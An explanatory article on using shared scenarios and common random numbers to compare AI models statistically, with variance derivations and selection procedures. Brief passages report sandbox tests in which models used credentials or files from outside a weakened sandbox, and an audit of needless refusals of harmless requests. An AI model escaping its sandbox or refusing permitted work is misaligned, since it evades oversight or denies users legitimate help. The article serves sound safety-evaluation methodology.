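# Common random numbers and shared test items in comparing AI models

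## What does it mean to compare AI models on common random numbers?

Common random numbers is a technique for comparing systems by computer simulation. Every system receives the same random inputs, so luck that affects them all equally cancels when the experimenter subtracts one result from another. Tests of AI models use the same idea, usually without the name, whenever they give several models the same questions.

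One example is Petri, an open-source safety-testing tool that Anthropic has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. One language model, the auditor, plays out a scenario with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript for behavior such as deception or cooperation with misuse. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran each model on the same 181 written scenarios, once with each of two auditors, and had three judges score each model's 362 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, with similar scores. If Anthropic had given each of them its own scenarios, a gap between their scores might only have meant that one got a harder set.

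Goldsman (2020), in *Comparing Systems*, simulated two queue layouts, one with a single line feeding two servers and one with two lines between which customers choose at random. He ran each layout 20 times for 1,000 minutes. With separate random customers for each layout, he estimated the difference in the time a customer spends in the system at −16.19, give or take 9.26. Using the same arrival and service times in both layouts gave −15.05, give or take 3.37. In comparing AI models, the safety scenarios correspond to the customers. The method doesn't require a random number generator, and Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, argue against tying the term to identical seeds (the numbers that fix a program's pseudorandom draws). They use it for any way of making two results depend on each other so that their difference varies less.

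Conway, Johnson and Maxwell brought common random numbers to the attention of operations researchers in 1959, and Conway returned to the technique in 1963, according to Nelson's *Stochastic Simulation Research in Management Science* (2004). *History of Improving Statistical Efficiency* (Barton, Nakayama and Schruben, 2017) quotes the 1959 paper, which presented the technique as the limiting case of blocking, the older practice of comparing treatments on material that is as uniform as possible. Conway and his coauthors also recognized that shared inputs correlate the results, which violates the independence that many standard statistical tests assume.

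### The variance identity

When we draw a scenario at random from a large pool, A is 1 if the first model fails it and 0 if not, and B is the same for the second model. The expected value E[A] is the average of A over endless draws, which is the first model's failure rate. The variance Var(A) is the average squared distance of A from E[A]. The covariance Cov(A, B) is the average product of A's and B's deviations from their means, and it is positive when each model is more likely to fail the scenarios that the other fails. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

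The quantity of interest is the paired difference, A − B on the same scenario. Its expected value is

$$E[A-B] = E[A] - E[B],$$

and this holds however A and B are related. The first model's failure rate does not depend on which scenarios the second model saw, provided that each model's scenarios come from the same pool in the same way. Shared and separate scenarios therefore aim at the same number.

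The spread around that number is another matter. Write a for A − E[A] and b for B − E[B]. Then (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, and averaging both sides over the pool gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance in the last term is zero when the scenarios are separate and independent, but usually not when they are shared. Glasserman and Yao point out that the systems determine the first two terms, and the experimenter can control only the covariance.

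The identity does not guarantee a positive covariance. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* (1979) reports simulations of an inventory system in which the covariance was negative, so sharing the inputs made the comparison worse. Barton and colleagues show that for two results with equal variance, a positive correlation raises the variance of their average by the same amount that it lowers the variance of half their difference. Separate scenarios are therefore better for estimating the average failure rate of several models rather than the gap between them.

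### A thousand shared scenarios

Suppose we test two models on the same 1,000 scenarios. Model A fails 30 and model B fails 50, including 20 that model A also fails.

| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 20 | 10 |
| A passes | 30 | 940 |

B's failure rate is 5% and A's is 3%, a difference of 2 percentage points. The standard error is the usual measure of how far this estimate might be from the difference in the whole pool. It is the standard deviation the estimate would have if the test were repeated many times with fresh scenarios. For an average over n scenarios, it equals the standard deviation across scenarios divided by the square root of n. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true difference in about 95% of such repetitions.

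An analyst who treats the two runs as independent adds the variances, 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, to get 0.0766. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.875 points, so the interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 3.7 points.

That ignores the 20 joint failures. If the models failed independently, we would expect only about 1.5 (3% of 5% of 1,000). The covariance is 0.02 − 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0185, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Subtracting twice the covariance leaves a variance of 0.0396, which gives a standard error of about 0.63 percentage points and an interval from roughly 0.8 to 3.2 points. Getting the same precision from separate scenarios would take about 1,930 per model.

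The table gives the same answer more quickly. On 960 of the scenarios, both models pass or both fail, so the paired difference is zero. All the evidence about which model fails more comes from the 40 discordant items, which one model fails and the other passes. B fails 30 of these and passes the other 10.

This calculation requires knowing how many items both models failed, which can't be worked out from their two published failure rates. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports rates from an Anthropic test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. The standard errors here assume exactly 1,800 scenarios, with every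 model tested on all of them. If the failures of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were unrelated, the 0.2-point gap between them would have a standard error of about 0.6 points and could easily be due to chance. The standard error would fall to about 0.1 points if Opus 5.5 failed every scenario that Mythos 5.2 failed, and the gap would start to look real. The gap to Mythos 5 is so large that the number of shared failures hardly matters.

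### Why the difference is the target

A 3% failure rate on a safety test means little by itself. Anthropic notes that Petri scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out the behavior being tested, which is largely arbitrary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same point about language-model tests in general.

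A comparison is usually followed by a choice, which simulation researchers make using ranking and selection, a set of statistical procedures for deciding how many samples to take from each candidate and which candidate to pick as best. In the common version that Goldsman describes, the experimenter first sets the smallest difference worth detecting. The procedure then guarantees a chosen probability of correct selection, say 95%, whenever the best candidate leads the runner-up by at least that much. Smaller leads fall in the indifference zone, where a wrong pick matters little.

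The probability of a correct selection depends on the differences between the models' means, not their overall level. If a harsher batch of scenarios adds 4 points to every model's failure rate, the ranking doesn't change. Noise that shifts all the models together therefore doesn't affect the choice, and testing them on the same inputs makes as much of the noise as possible shared in this way.

Comparing K models means estimating K(K − 1)/2 pairwise differences, so ten models require 45. Testing each pair separately makes a false alarm more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead proposes fitting a single statistical model to all the scores at once, which reproduces the ordinary paired test as a special case.

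### What the models can share

Two models can take "the same test" in several senses, each of which removes a different part of the noise. The most obvious is that they get the same items (prompts, questions or scenarios). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares using different items for each model to giving two students exams from different years. If one scores 50% and the other 60%, the second may have had an easier exam. The same gap would be stronger evidence that the second student is better if both had taken the same exam.

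A scenario may also include chance events, such as a simulated customer's mood or a market price. The experimenter can expose each model to the same events by fixing the environment's seed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reuses each seed under alternative interventions in an economic simulation with many agents, so both runs start from the same conditions and face the same shocks. The evidence comes from one simulator and one type of intervention, so the reduction in variance may be different in other settings.

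In tests of AI agents, fixing the random seed often does not keep the environment the same. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave three agents the same 12 tasks, such as refund requests and staff onboarding. A separate language model played the user and answered the agent's questions. Two agents that ask different questions get different replies, so their runs diverge even on the same task. The institutes also chose to build their tool environments independently, to see the same problem under different conditions, so their results come from the same tasks in different environments.

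Scores also vary because a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a failure on one run and a pass on another. Sharing test items does not reduce this variation, but sharing the random draws can. *Cord* (2026), a paper on a way of generating text with diffusion language models, contains a short proof for one prompt answered under different generation settings. Let u be the shared draw and m(u) the average score for that draw over all the settings. Using one u for two randomly chosen settings lowers the variance of the difference in their scores by 2 Var[m(u)], which is never negative. The gain is zero if the model always takes its most likely token, because there is no draw to share. Sharing draws between different models is harder. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because it only works on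 the exact same model.

The last thing evaluators can share across models is the grader. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, says that scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should stay constant in a test of whether a given prompt suits a given model, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may have to prompt each one differently. When one model's score is subtracted from another's, any harshness the shared grader applies equally to both cancels out, but its moment-to-moment inconsistency does not, because it reads a different transcript for each model.

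Anthropic's Petri comparison uses the same scenarios and judges for every model. The environment is only partly shared, because the auditor improvises around its instructions and reacts to each model's behavior. Each model samples its own tokens at its default settings.

### These scenarios, or scenarios like them

Miller assumes that a test's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". Under that assumption, the standard error of 0.63 points in the worked example describes how much the result would vary with a new draw of scenarios.

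Someone who cares only about these 1,000 scenarios can do without that supposition. If both models respond the same way every time, A fails 20 fewer scenarios than B, and this is a count with no error bar. If their responses vary between tries, some uncertainty remains, but more tries on the same list will shrink it. Wang calls this part prediction noise and the part that comes from the choice of items data noise. For a single model's score, the two add up:

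$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}.$$

The same split applies to the paired difference. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise.

A model that does better on a fixed list of questions may not do better on other questions of the same kind. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52, with no randomness in the answers. The second model is better on that list, but a lead of two is negligible evidence about other such questions, since each model's score would typically move by about five from one set of 100 to the next. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, separates "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider universe of similar ones. Some pairs of real models may differ significantly on the first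 measure but not the second on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

Wang would keep the fixed-list reading for special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a particular open problem in mathematics. A regulator's checklist of forbidden behaviors might be another. Most safety comparisons are meant to apply beyond the scenarios tested, but the wider population is hard to define because researchers write scenarios to provoke particular behavior rather than drawing them at random from the situations a deployed model will meet. The most natural population for a Petri score is therefore the set of scenarios that the same people might have written in the same way. A standard error covers the uncertainty in generalizing from 181 of those scenarios to the rest of that set, but not from that set to real use. If the scenarios suit one model better than another, writing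 more of them in the same way will not remove that advantage.

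## When do shared random inputs reduce variance, and when do they increase it?

Sharing random inputs reduces the variance of the difference between two systems' results when it makes the results rise and fall together, and increases it when it makes one rise as the other falls. For example, let U be uniform on [0, 1], which has variance 1/12, and suppose the first system's result is U. If the second system's result is an independent draw from the same distribution, the variances add and the difference has variance 1/6. If the second result is also U, the difference is always 0, so its variance is 0. If the second result is 1 − U, the difference is 2U − 1, which has variance 4 × 1/12 = 1/3.

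The second result is uniform on [0, 1] in all three cases, so you can't distinguish the cases by looking at the second system alone. Yet in the third case, using the same random number for both systems doubled the variance of the comparison relative to using separate ones.

### Results that rise together

Call a function increasing if raising an input never lowers the output. If f and g are both increasing functions of U, their covariance cannot be negative. To see why, draw a second, independent number V from the same distribution. Whichever of U and V is larger, f(U) − f(V) and g(U) − g(V) never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative. The average of that product is

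$$E\big[(f(U)-f(V))(g(U)-g(V))\big] = 2\operatorname{Cov}(f(U), g(U)),$$

which means the covariance is zero or positive. If f rises with U while g falls, the same argument makes it zero or negative.

The result also holds for increasing functions of many independent random numbers, which is what a simulation needs. *Comparing Stochastic Systems Using Regenerative Simulation with Common Random Numbers* (Heidelberger and Iglehart, 1978) applies it to Markov chains, whose next state depends only on the present state and fresh randomness. A chain is stochastically monotone if a higher present state never lowers the chance that the next state will exceed any given level. Waiting times in a single-server queue have this property. The next customer's wait is the current customer's wait plus service time, minus the gap between their arrivals (or zero if that is negative), so a longer wait now never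 shortens the next one.

Their theorem covers two monotone chains driven by the same random numbers, where each chain's state increases with those numbers. If the performance measure rises with the state in both systems, the covariance is zero or positive, under some technical conditions. If the measure rises with the state in one system and falls in the other, the covariance is zero or negative, and they recommend feeding each random number U to one system and 1 − U to the other.

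The savings were large where the theorem applied. In eight comparisons of queues and machine-repair shops, runs with shared random numbers needed only 3% to 19% as many simulation steps as independent runs for the same precision. For inventory policies, sharing saved only about 3% to 4% of the steps. Heidelberger and Iglehart had expected the technique to suit these policies, because it seems fair to test two ordering policies against the same customer demand.

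The reorder rule explains this. In one comparison, the first policy refilled the stock to 10 units whenever it fell below 6, and the second refilled to 11 whenever it fell below 5. Suppose both start a period with 7 units. If customers buy one unit, both are left with 6. If customers buy two, the second policy is left with 5 units, but the first falls below its threshold of 6 and refills to 10. The extra sale lowers one stock level and raises the other, so neither policy's stock is an increasing or a decreasing function of demand.

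Wright and Ramsay (1979) ran the inventory simulations mentioned earlier, in which the correlation was actually negative.

### Inversion, and whether sharing is the best choice

Even when sharing random numbers reduces variance, another way of linking the two runs might reduce it more. Glasserman and Yao argue that we can't meaningfully ask whether common random numbers are optimal until we specify how the simulation turns random numbers into results. A single uniform random number U has infinitely many digits, so one system could use the odd-numbered digits and the other the even-numbered ones, and their results would be independent even though both systems used U. Sharing U doesn't by itself restrict how the two results depend on each other, because a suitable way of generating them from U can produce any possible dependence.

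Simulations usually turn U into a draw by inversion, treating U as a percentile: if U is 0.9, the simulation returns the value that 90% of draws fall below. For service times that follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the formula is −m ln(1 − U). Suppose two servers have mean service times of 1 and 2 minutes, so their variances are 1 and 4. If the servers use separate random numbers, the difference between their times has variance 5. Inversion with a shared U makes the second time exactly twice the first, which reduces the variance of the difference to 1.

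If the programmer of the second simulation writes −2 ln(U) instead, the second server's times are still generated correctly, since U and 1 − U have the same uniform distribution. But a high U now makes the first server slow and the second one fast. The covariance is about −1.29, which raises the variance of the difference to about 7.6, more than if the two simulations had used different seeds.

Inversion is essentially the only increasing way to turn U into a draw from a given distribution, which is why it has a special place in the theory. Glasserman and Yao's Proposition 2.1 covers two single random quantities, X and Y. Of all the ways X and Y can depend on each other, inversion with a shared U gives the largest covariance between any increasing function of X and any increasing function of Y. The proposition also applies to any score that is higher when high values are matched with high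 and low with low.

For whole simulations with many random inputs, the best possible dependence is rarely known and might be impractical to produce. Proposition 2.2 therefore covers a narrower case, in which the two sampling programs are fixed and only corresponding random numbers can depend on each other (the first with the first, and so on). If the programs and the performance measures are all increasing and continuous from the right, no allowed dependence reduces variance more than using identical numbers. A different pair of programs might still reduce it further.

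Inversion is also convenient because it uses exactly one random number per draw. Some faster methods propose a value, reject it and try again, so they can use any number of random numbers per draw, and the two runs may stop using the same random numbers for the same draws. But L'Ecuyer and Buist (2006), in *Variance Reduction in the Simulation of Call Centers*, tried such a rejection method for service times and found no significant difference from inversion. The service times in the two runs differed only in scale, so the method accepted and rejected the same proposals in both.

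### When events change order

It can be hard to tell whether a complicated simulation is increasing in its inputs. Glasserman and Yao suggest looking at what happens when events change order. In a queue with one server and one kind of customer, the nth departure happens at

$$\text{service time}_n + \max(\text{arrival}_n,\ \text{departure}_{n-1}).$$

Addition and taking a maximum are both increasing and continuous, so longer service times never make departures earlier, and a small change in a service time changes departure times only slightly.

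Glasserman and Yao prove that event times have this kind of structure if no event ever cancels another already scheduled and swapping the order of events leaves the same kinds of events pending. Sharing random numbers then reduces variance in comparisons of event times, or at least doesn't raise it, as long as larger random numbers produce longer durations in each program.

A queue with two classes of customers breaks the second condition, because swapping the order of a class 1 and a class 2 arrival changes which class departs next. Making class 1 customers arrive faster delays class 2, so sharing can raise the variance, especially when the experimenter compares class 1 departures in one system with class 2 departures in the other. Sharing is safe in the same queue if the two systems differ only in their service times, because then the arrivals cannot change order. The risk depends on whether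 the change under study can reorder events in a harmful way. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Glasserman and Yao offer them as a guide for systems that only roughly satisfy them.

### Why small changes gain most

An increasing relationship guarantees only that the covariance isn't negative. Large gains come from continuity, meaning that two nearly identical systems should give nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. If the mean of the exponential service times in the earlier example changes from m to m + h, the difference with a shared U is −h ln(1 − U). Its variance is h², so halving h cuts the variance to a quarter. With separate random numbers, the variance is m² + (m + h)², which approaches 2m² as h shrinks, so the noise soon becomes much larger than the effect.

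Glasserman and Yao show that the variance shrinks at least as fast as h² if the output changes by at most a multiple of h. This multiple may vary between runs but must have a finite mean square. If the output is only continuous at the starting value, the variance still goes to zero but may do so more slowly.

L'Ecuyer and Buist measured this in a simulated call center, where they counted the calls each day that waited less than 20 seconds. They shortened the average service time by 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and simulated 10,000 days for each comparison. The table gives the variance of the daily difference in this count.

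| Cut in mean service time | Separate random numbers | Shared seed, one stream | Shared and synchronized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 192,680 | 11,036 | 9,307 |
| 1% | 160,486 | 2,417 | 122 |
| 0.1% | 157,745 | 1,979 | 5 |

The smallest cut improves the count by a little under one call a day. With separate random numbers, the standard error is still about 4 calls after 10,000 days, so the estimate is useless. The synchronized runs reduce the standard error to about 0.02 calls.

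The count jumps by whole calls instead of changing smoothly, so the h² rate doesn't apply. L'Ecuyer and Buist prove a slower rate, in which the variance shrinks almost in proportion to h.

### Synchronization

The last two columns of the table differ only in synchronization, which means using each random number for the same purpose in both runs. Reusing a seed does not achieve this by itself. A standard random number generator produces a fixed sequence from a given seed, and the program uses the numbers in order. If one run uses an extra number, every later draw in that run shifts by one place.

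Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, show how easily two runs can use the same random number for different purposes. Their program uses one random number to decide whether a person becomes infected and, if so, another to set the incubation time. Without a vaccine, the first number infects person 1, the second sets that person's incubation time and the third decides whether person 2 is infected. With a vaccine, the first number no longer infects person 1, so no incubation time is needed and the second number decides whether person 2 is infected. Vaccinating person 1 therefore changes which random number is used for person 2, although nothing in the disease model connects them.

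Each run is still a correct simulation on its own, and the average difference is still right, but the runs are less closely matched. According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024), two epidemic simulations with the same seed lose much of their correlation after the first difference between them. A purely beneficial vaccine can then appear to increase disease in some pairs of runs.

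A common remedy is to give each kind of random input its own stream. Wright and Ramsay found that sharing all of these separate streams across the policies usually, but not always, reduced variance the most. Glasserman and Yao use continuity to justify matching corresponding inputs, such as arrival times with arrival times. If the two systems are close enough, this matching reduces variance more than any other assignment that changes the results. Monotonicity alone doesn't justify it, since using one system's service stream to generate the other's arrivals would also give a covariance of zero or more.

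Two runs can lose synchronization even with separate streams. In the call center, a caller may hang up in one run and get an answer in the other, so only one run needs that caller's service time. L'Ecuyer and Buist got the best results by drawing a service time and a patience time for every caller and discarding the ones they didn't need, but they warn that a different scheme may work better for other systems.

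Klein and colleagues give every type of decision its own stream of random numbers and every simulated person a fixed place in each stream. This cut the number of runs needed by more than a factor of ten in some applications. Buffalo and colleagues calculate each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", so the order of the draws doesn't matter.

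Whoever designs the comparison still has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues imagine a patient who sees a different health worker in each run. The random draw for infection could be tied to the appointment, in which case both runs share it, or to the particular patient and worker, in which case they don't. Tests of AI agents involve the same decision. If a simulated customer's mood is random, the evaluator could tie it to the third turn of the conversation or to the question the agent asks. Once the conversations diverge, these two choices match different moments, and if one agent refuses and ends the conversation early, the later moments in the other conversation have no counterpart.

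### What this requires of an AI test

When two language models answer the same list of questions, the randomly chosen item takes the place of U. Sharing it helps if the items can be ordered so that both models become more likely to fail from one item to the next. The earlier argument then shows that the two failure probabilities have a covariance of zero or more, and so do the actual failures if the models answer independently once the item is fixed. The order of difficulty doesn't have to be exactly the same for both models, but mostly the same items should be hard for both or, in a safety test, dangerous for both.

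Shared items can increase the variance of the difference between two models' scores even when one model is better on every item. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a standard statistical model of test scores in which some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, but the stronger model always has the better chance. Suppose a strong and a weak model pass one kind of item 90% and 10% of the time, and another kind 60% and 40% of the time. The strong model does better on both kinds, but its pass rate is higher on the first kind, while the weak model's is higher on the second. In an even mix of the two kinds, the covariance between the models' scores is therefore negative.

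Shared items also reduce variance greatly when the two models differ only slightly. If the models have different outcomes on a share d of the items, the squared paired difference is 1 on those items and 0 on the rest, so the variance of the paired difference is at most d. For example, if a model fails 20% of scenarios and an adjustment flips the outcome on 1% of them without changing the overall rate, the variance is 0.01, compared with 0.32 when the two versions are tested on separate scenarios. Randomness in the models' own answers can undo much of this reduction by flipping many more outcomes than the adjustment did.

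Safety tests can fail the ordering condition when they count both refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones as mistakes. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, found almost no correlation between the two error rates across models.

In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, the rate of needless refusals ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Some models rarely complied with harmful requests but often refused harmless ones, and others did the reverse.

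For example, such a pair might be tested on items from a large pool in which half the requests are harmful and half only sound harmful. Model A refuses 40% of the harmless requests and never complies with a harmful one. Model B never refuses a harmless request but complies with 20% of the harmful ones. A's overall failure rate is 20% and B's is 10%, and they never fail on the same item, so the covariance of their failures is 0 − 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02. The variance of the difference is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 per item on separate random samples and 0.25 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.29 on a shared sample. The evaluator would need 1,160 shared items to match the precision of 1,000 separate items for each model.

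The extra noise comes from the mix of requests. A sample that happens to contain more harmless requests makes A look worse and B look better. If the evaluator fixes the mix at 500 of each kind, the variance falls to 0.20 whether or not the models share items. Reporting the two error rates separately also avoids this noise and shows that the models fail in different ways.

When the theory gives no clear answer, a trial run can show whether sharing random inputs reduces the variance. Heidelberger and Iglehart recommend independent simulations if preliminary runs suggest that sharing will raise it. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* also uses pilot runs to choose among sharing numbers across systems, pairing U with 1 − U within each system, and doing both. Doing both can backfire because it also links one system's run on U to the other's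 run on 1 − U. For two language models, a pilot on a few hundred shared items is enough for a rough estimate of the covariance, unless failures are very rare.

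## How do ranking-and-selection procedures use the correlation?

Ranking-and-selection procedures usually test the candidates on a few items first, then use the results to decide how many more to run. Sharing items can reduce that number only if the procedure estimates the variance of the differences between candidates. Older procedures estimate each candidate's variance separately and ignore the covariance, so they require about as many items as if each candidate had been tested on different items. Both kinds of procedure look for the candidate with the highest average score, which may not be the one that most often does best on a single item.

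### Procedures that assume independent candidates

Bechhofer's procedure of 1954 is probably the first in the field, according to Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*. It assumes that all k candidates have the same known variance σ². Each candidate then needs

$$n = \frac{2h^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

items, rounded up, where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constant h depends on k and on α, the chance of a wrong selection that the experimenter will accept.

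The 2σ² in this formula is the variance of the difference between two independent scores, so the formula does not account for correlation. If shared items gave every pair of candidates a correlation of ρ, that variance would be 2σ²(1 − ρ), and a correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of items needed.

Rinott extended the procedure in 1978 to variances that are unknown and unequal. The experimenter runs n₀ items on each candidate, computes each candidate's sample variance Sᵢ², and sets that candidate's total at

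$$N_i = \max\{n_0,\ \lceil (hS_i/\delta)^2 \rceil\},$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Here h takes a larger value, to allow for error in the variance estimates. Goldsman and Nelson (1998), in *Statistical Screening, Selection, and Multiple Comparison Procedures in Computer Simulation*, stress that Rinott's procedure assumes independent runs of each system.

For the two models that failed 3% and 5% of a thousand scenarios, the sample sizes from Rinott's formula don't depend on whether the models have 20 failures in common or none. The formula also assigns the second model, which has the higher variance, about 63% more scenarios than the first, so many of the second model's results would have no matching result from the first to subtract.

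An evaluator can still run Rinott's procedure on shared inputs. In *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection*, Chen (2001) tried this with ten candidates whose true means were the integers from 1 to 10, where the lowest was best. Each had a standard deviation of 6, δ was 0.9 and the target was 95% correct selections. With separate random numbers, the procedure took 6,725 runs on average and chose correctly in 99.68% of 10,000 trials. With shared random numbers, it took 6,637 runs on average and chose correctly in every trial.

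All ten candidates in this test had identical noise, so the second candidate scored exactly one point above the first on every run. A single run of each candidate would have identified the best, but the procedure used more than 660 runs of each.

Chen also tested a variant that samples a candidate less if it trails badly after the first stage. Sharing raised the variant's rate of correct selection from 95.23% to 99.96%, but the average number of runs rose slightly, from 1,542 to 1,621. Sharing again gave the experimenter more accuracy than requested instead of saving runs.

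With three or more candidates, sharing random numbers or test items isn't guaranteed to make selection more accurate. Chen proves that a positive covariance makes the best candidate more likely to beat any one rival. But to be selected, it must beat all of them at once, and sharing also changes how those comparisons depend on each other.

### Clark and Yang: a variance for every pair

Clark and Yang (1986), in *A Bonferroni Selection Procedure When Using Common Random Numbers with Unknown Variances*, designed their procedure for shared inputs. All k candidates run on the same n₀ items. For each pair of candidates i and l, the experimenter takes the paired differences Dⱼ, one for each item j, and computes their sample variance:

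$$S_{il}^2 = \frac{1}{n_0-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\left(D_j-\bar D\right)^2.$$

A positive covariance makes this number smaller, and no one has to estimate the covariance itself. Every candidate then runs on the same total number of items,

$$N = \max\Big\{n_0,\ \max_{i\neq l}\big\lceil t^2S_{il}^2/\delta^2\big\rceil\Big\},$$

and the one with the highest average wins. The pair with the largest variance therefore sets the sample size for everyone.

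The constant t comes from Bonferroni's inequality, by which the chance of at least one of several errors is no more than the sum of their individual chances. The best candidate can lose to any of k − 1 rivals, so the procedure limits the chance of each of these errors to α/(k − 1). With four candidates and α = 0.05, that is 1.67% per rival. The procedure sets t to the value that a t-distributed variable exceeds with that probability. It uses the t-distribution because the variance is estimated from n₀ observations. In this example, if n₀ = 20, t is about 2.29.

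The inequality holds however the errors depend on each other, so the procedure needs no assumption about the correlations. But the resulting bound counts overlapping errors more than once. If an unlucky sample makes the best candidate lose to three rivals, the bound counts three mistakes. Clark and Yang found their procedure more efficient than an older one for independent samples when sharing removed a large part of the variance. Nakayama's *Multiple Comparisons with the Best Using Common Random Numbers for Steady-State Simulations* recommends a method built on the same idea only for five systems or fewer, because with more systems the loss from overcounting outweighs the benefit of sharing.

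### Nelson and Matejcik: one variance for all pairs

Nelson and Matejcik (1995), in *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation*, presented a procedure that needs fewer runs but assumes more. Write Yᵢ for candidate i's score on a random item. The assumption, sphericity, is that some constants τ² and ψ₁, …, ψₖ satisfy

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_i)=2\psi_i+\tau^2,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(Y_i,Y_l)=\psi_i+\psi_l.$$

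For every pair of candidates, the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance is 2τ². This is the variance of the paired difference, so all paired differences must have the same variance, even if the candidates' own variances differ. The simplest example is a set of candidates with equal variances and equal correlations.

Since there is only one variance to estimate, the procedure pools the first-stage data from all the candidates:

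$$S^2=\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\left(Y_{ij}-\bar Y_{i\cdot}-\bar Y_{\cdot j}+\bar Y_{\cdot\cdot}\right)^2}{(k-1)(n_0-1)}.$$

Here Yᵢⱼ is candidate i's score on item j. The formula subtracts the candidate's average over the items and the item's average over the candidates, then adds back the overall average. This leaves the item-by-model interaction plus random noise, so an item that is equally hard for every candidate contributes nothing.

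S² works out to be the average of all the pairwise variances, whereas Clark and Yang use the largest. The common sample size is

$$N=\max\{n_0,\ \lceil (gS/\delta)^2\rceil\}.$$

The constant g plays the same role as t but is smaller, because it accounts for the overlap between errors instead of adding up their probabilities, and because pooling makes the variance estimate more reliable. For four candidates, α = 0.05 and n₀ = 20, g is about 2.10, so the procedure needs about 16% fewer items than Clark and Yang's even when every pairwise variance is the same.

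The same runs also give confidence intervals for each candidate's gap to the best of the others. If δ is 2 percentage points and a model finishes 1 point behind the winner, its interval runs from 3 points worse to 1 point better. Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005), in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, note that these intervals help when the experimenter might prefer a slightly worse system for another reason, such as cost.

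Sphericity, the assumption that all pairwise differences have the same variance, is doubtful when some of the AI models are closely related. Suppose two versions of one model have different outcomes on 2% of items, and each differs from an unrelated model on 10%. The variances of the three pairwise differences are then roughly 0.02, 0.10 and 0.10, which average 0.073. A sample size based on that average is about 27% too small for a pair with variance 0.10. If the unrelated model is best and leads both versions by exactly δ, the chance of selecting it falls from the intended 95% to about 93%.

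That is a small loss, and Nelson and Matejcik warn that the procedure may fall slightly short of its target when the assumption fails. Nakayama found a larger shortfall when testing the corresponding confidence intervals, which were supposed to be right 90% of the time, on four queues, some busier than others. In the longest simulations, with all random inputs shared, the intervals that assumed sphericity were right 82.6% of the time, and the Bonferroni intervals were right 94.2% of the time. Sphericity probably describes these queues poorly, since the length of a busy queue varies much more than that of a quiet one.

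### What the weaker assumption costs

Chick and Inoue (2000), in *New Results on Procedures That Select the Best System Using CRN*, ran both procedures on five artificial candidates whose scores had equal variances and a correlation of 0.75, so sphericity held exactly, which favors Nelson and Matejcik's procedure. The first stage had ten runs per candidate, δ was about 0.316 and the target was 95% correct selections. The table gives averages over 3,000 repetitions.

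| Variance of each candidate | Procedure | Second-stage runs | Share of correct selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nelson–Matejcik | 73 | 0.854 |
| 1 | Clark–Yang | 325 | 0.971 |
| 4 | Nelson–Matejcik | 449 | 0.851 |
| 4 | Clark–Yang | 1,178 | 0.949 |

The run counts are totals for all five candidates and exclude the 50 first-stage runs. With a variance of 1, Nelson and Matejcik's procedure added about 15 runs per candidate and Clark and Yang's added 65. Including the first stage, the totals are 123 and 375.

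The 95% guarantee didn't apply to Nelson and Matejcik's 0.854, because Chick and Inoue spaced the true means only δ/2 apart and the guarantee doesn't cover leads that small. The best candidate led the runner-up by 0.158. After about 25 runs per candidate, the standard error of that difference is √(0.5/25), or 0.14, so the best candidate has about an 87% chance of finishing ahead of the runner-up and a slightly lower chance of beating all four rivals. Clark and Yang's procedure did better because it took three times as many runs, though its guarantee doesn't cover such small leads either.

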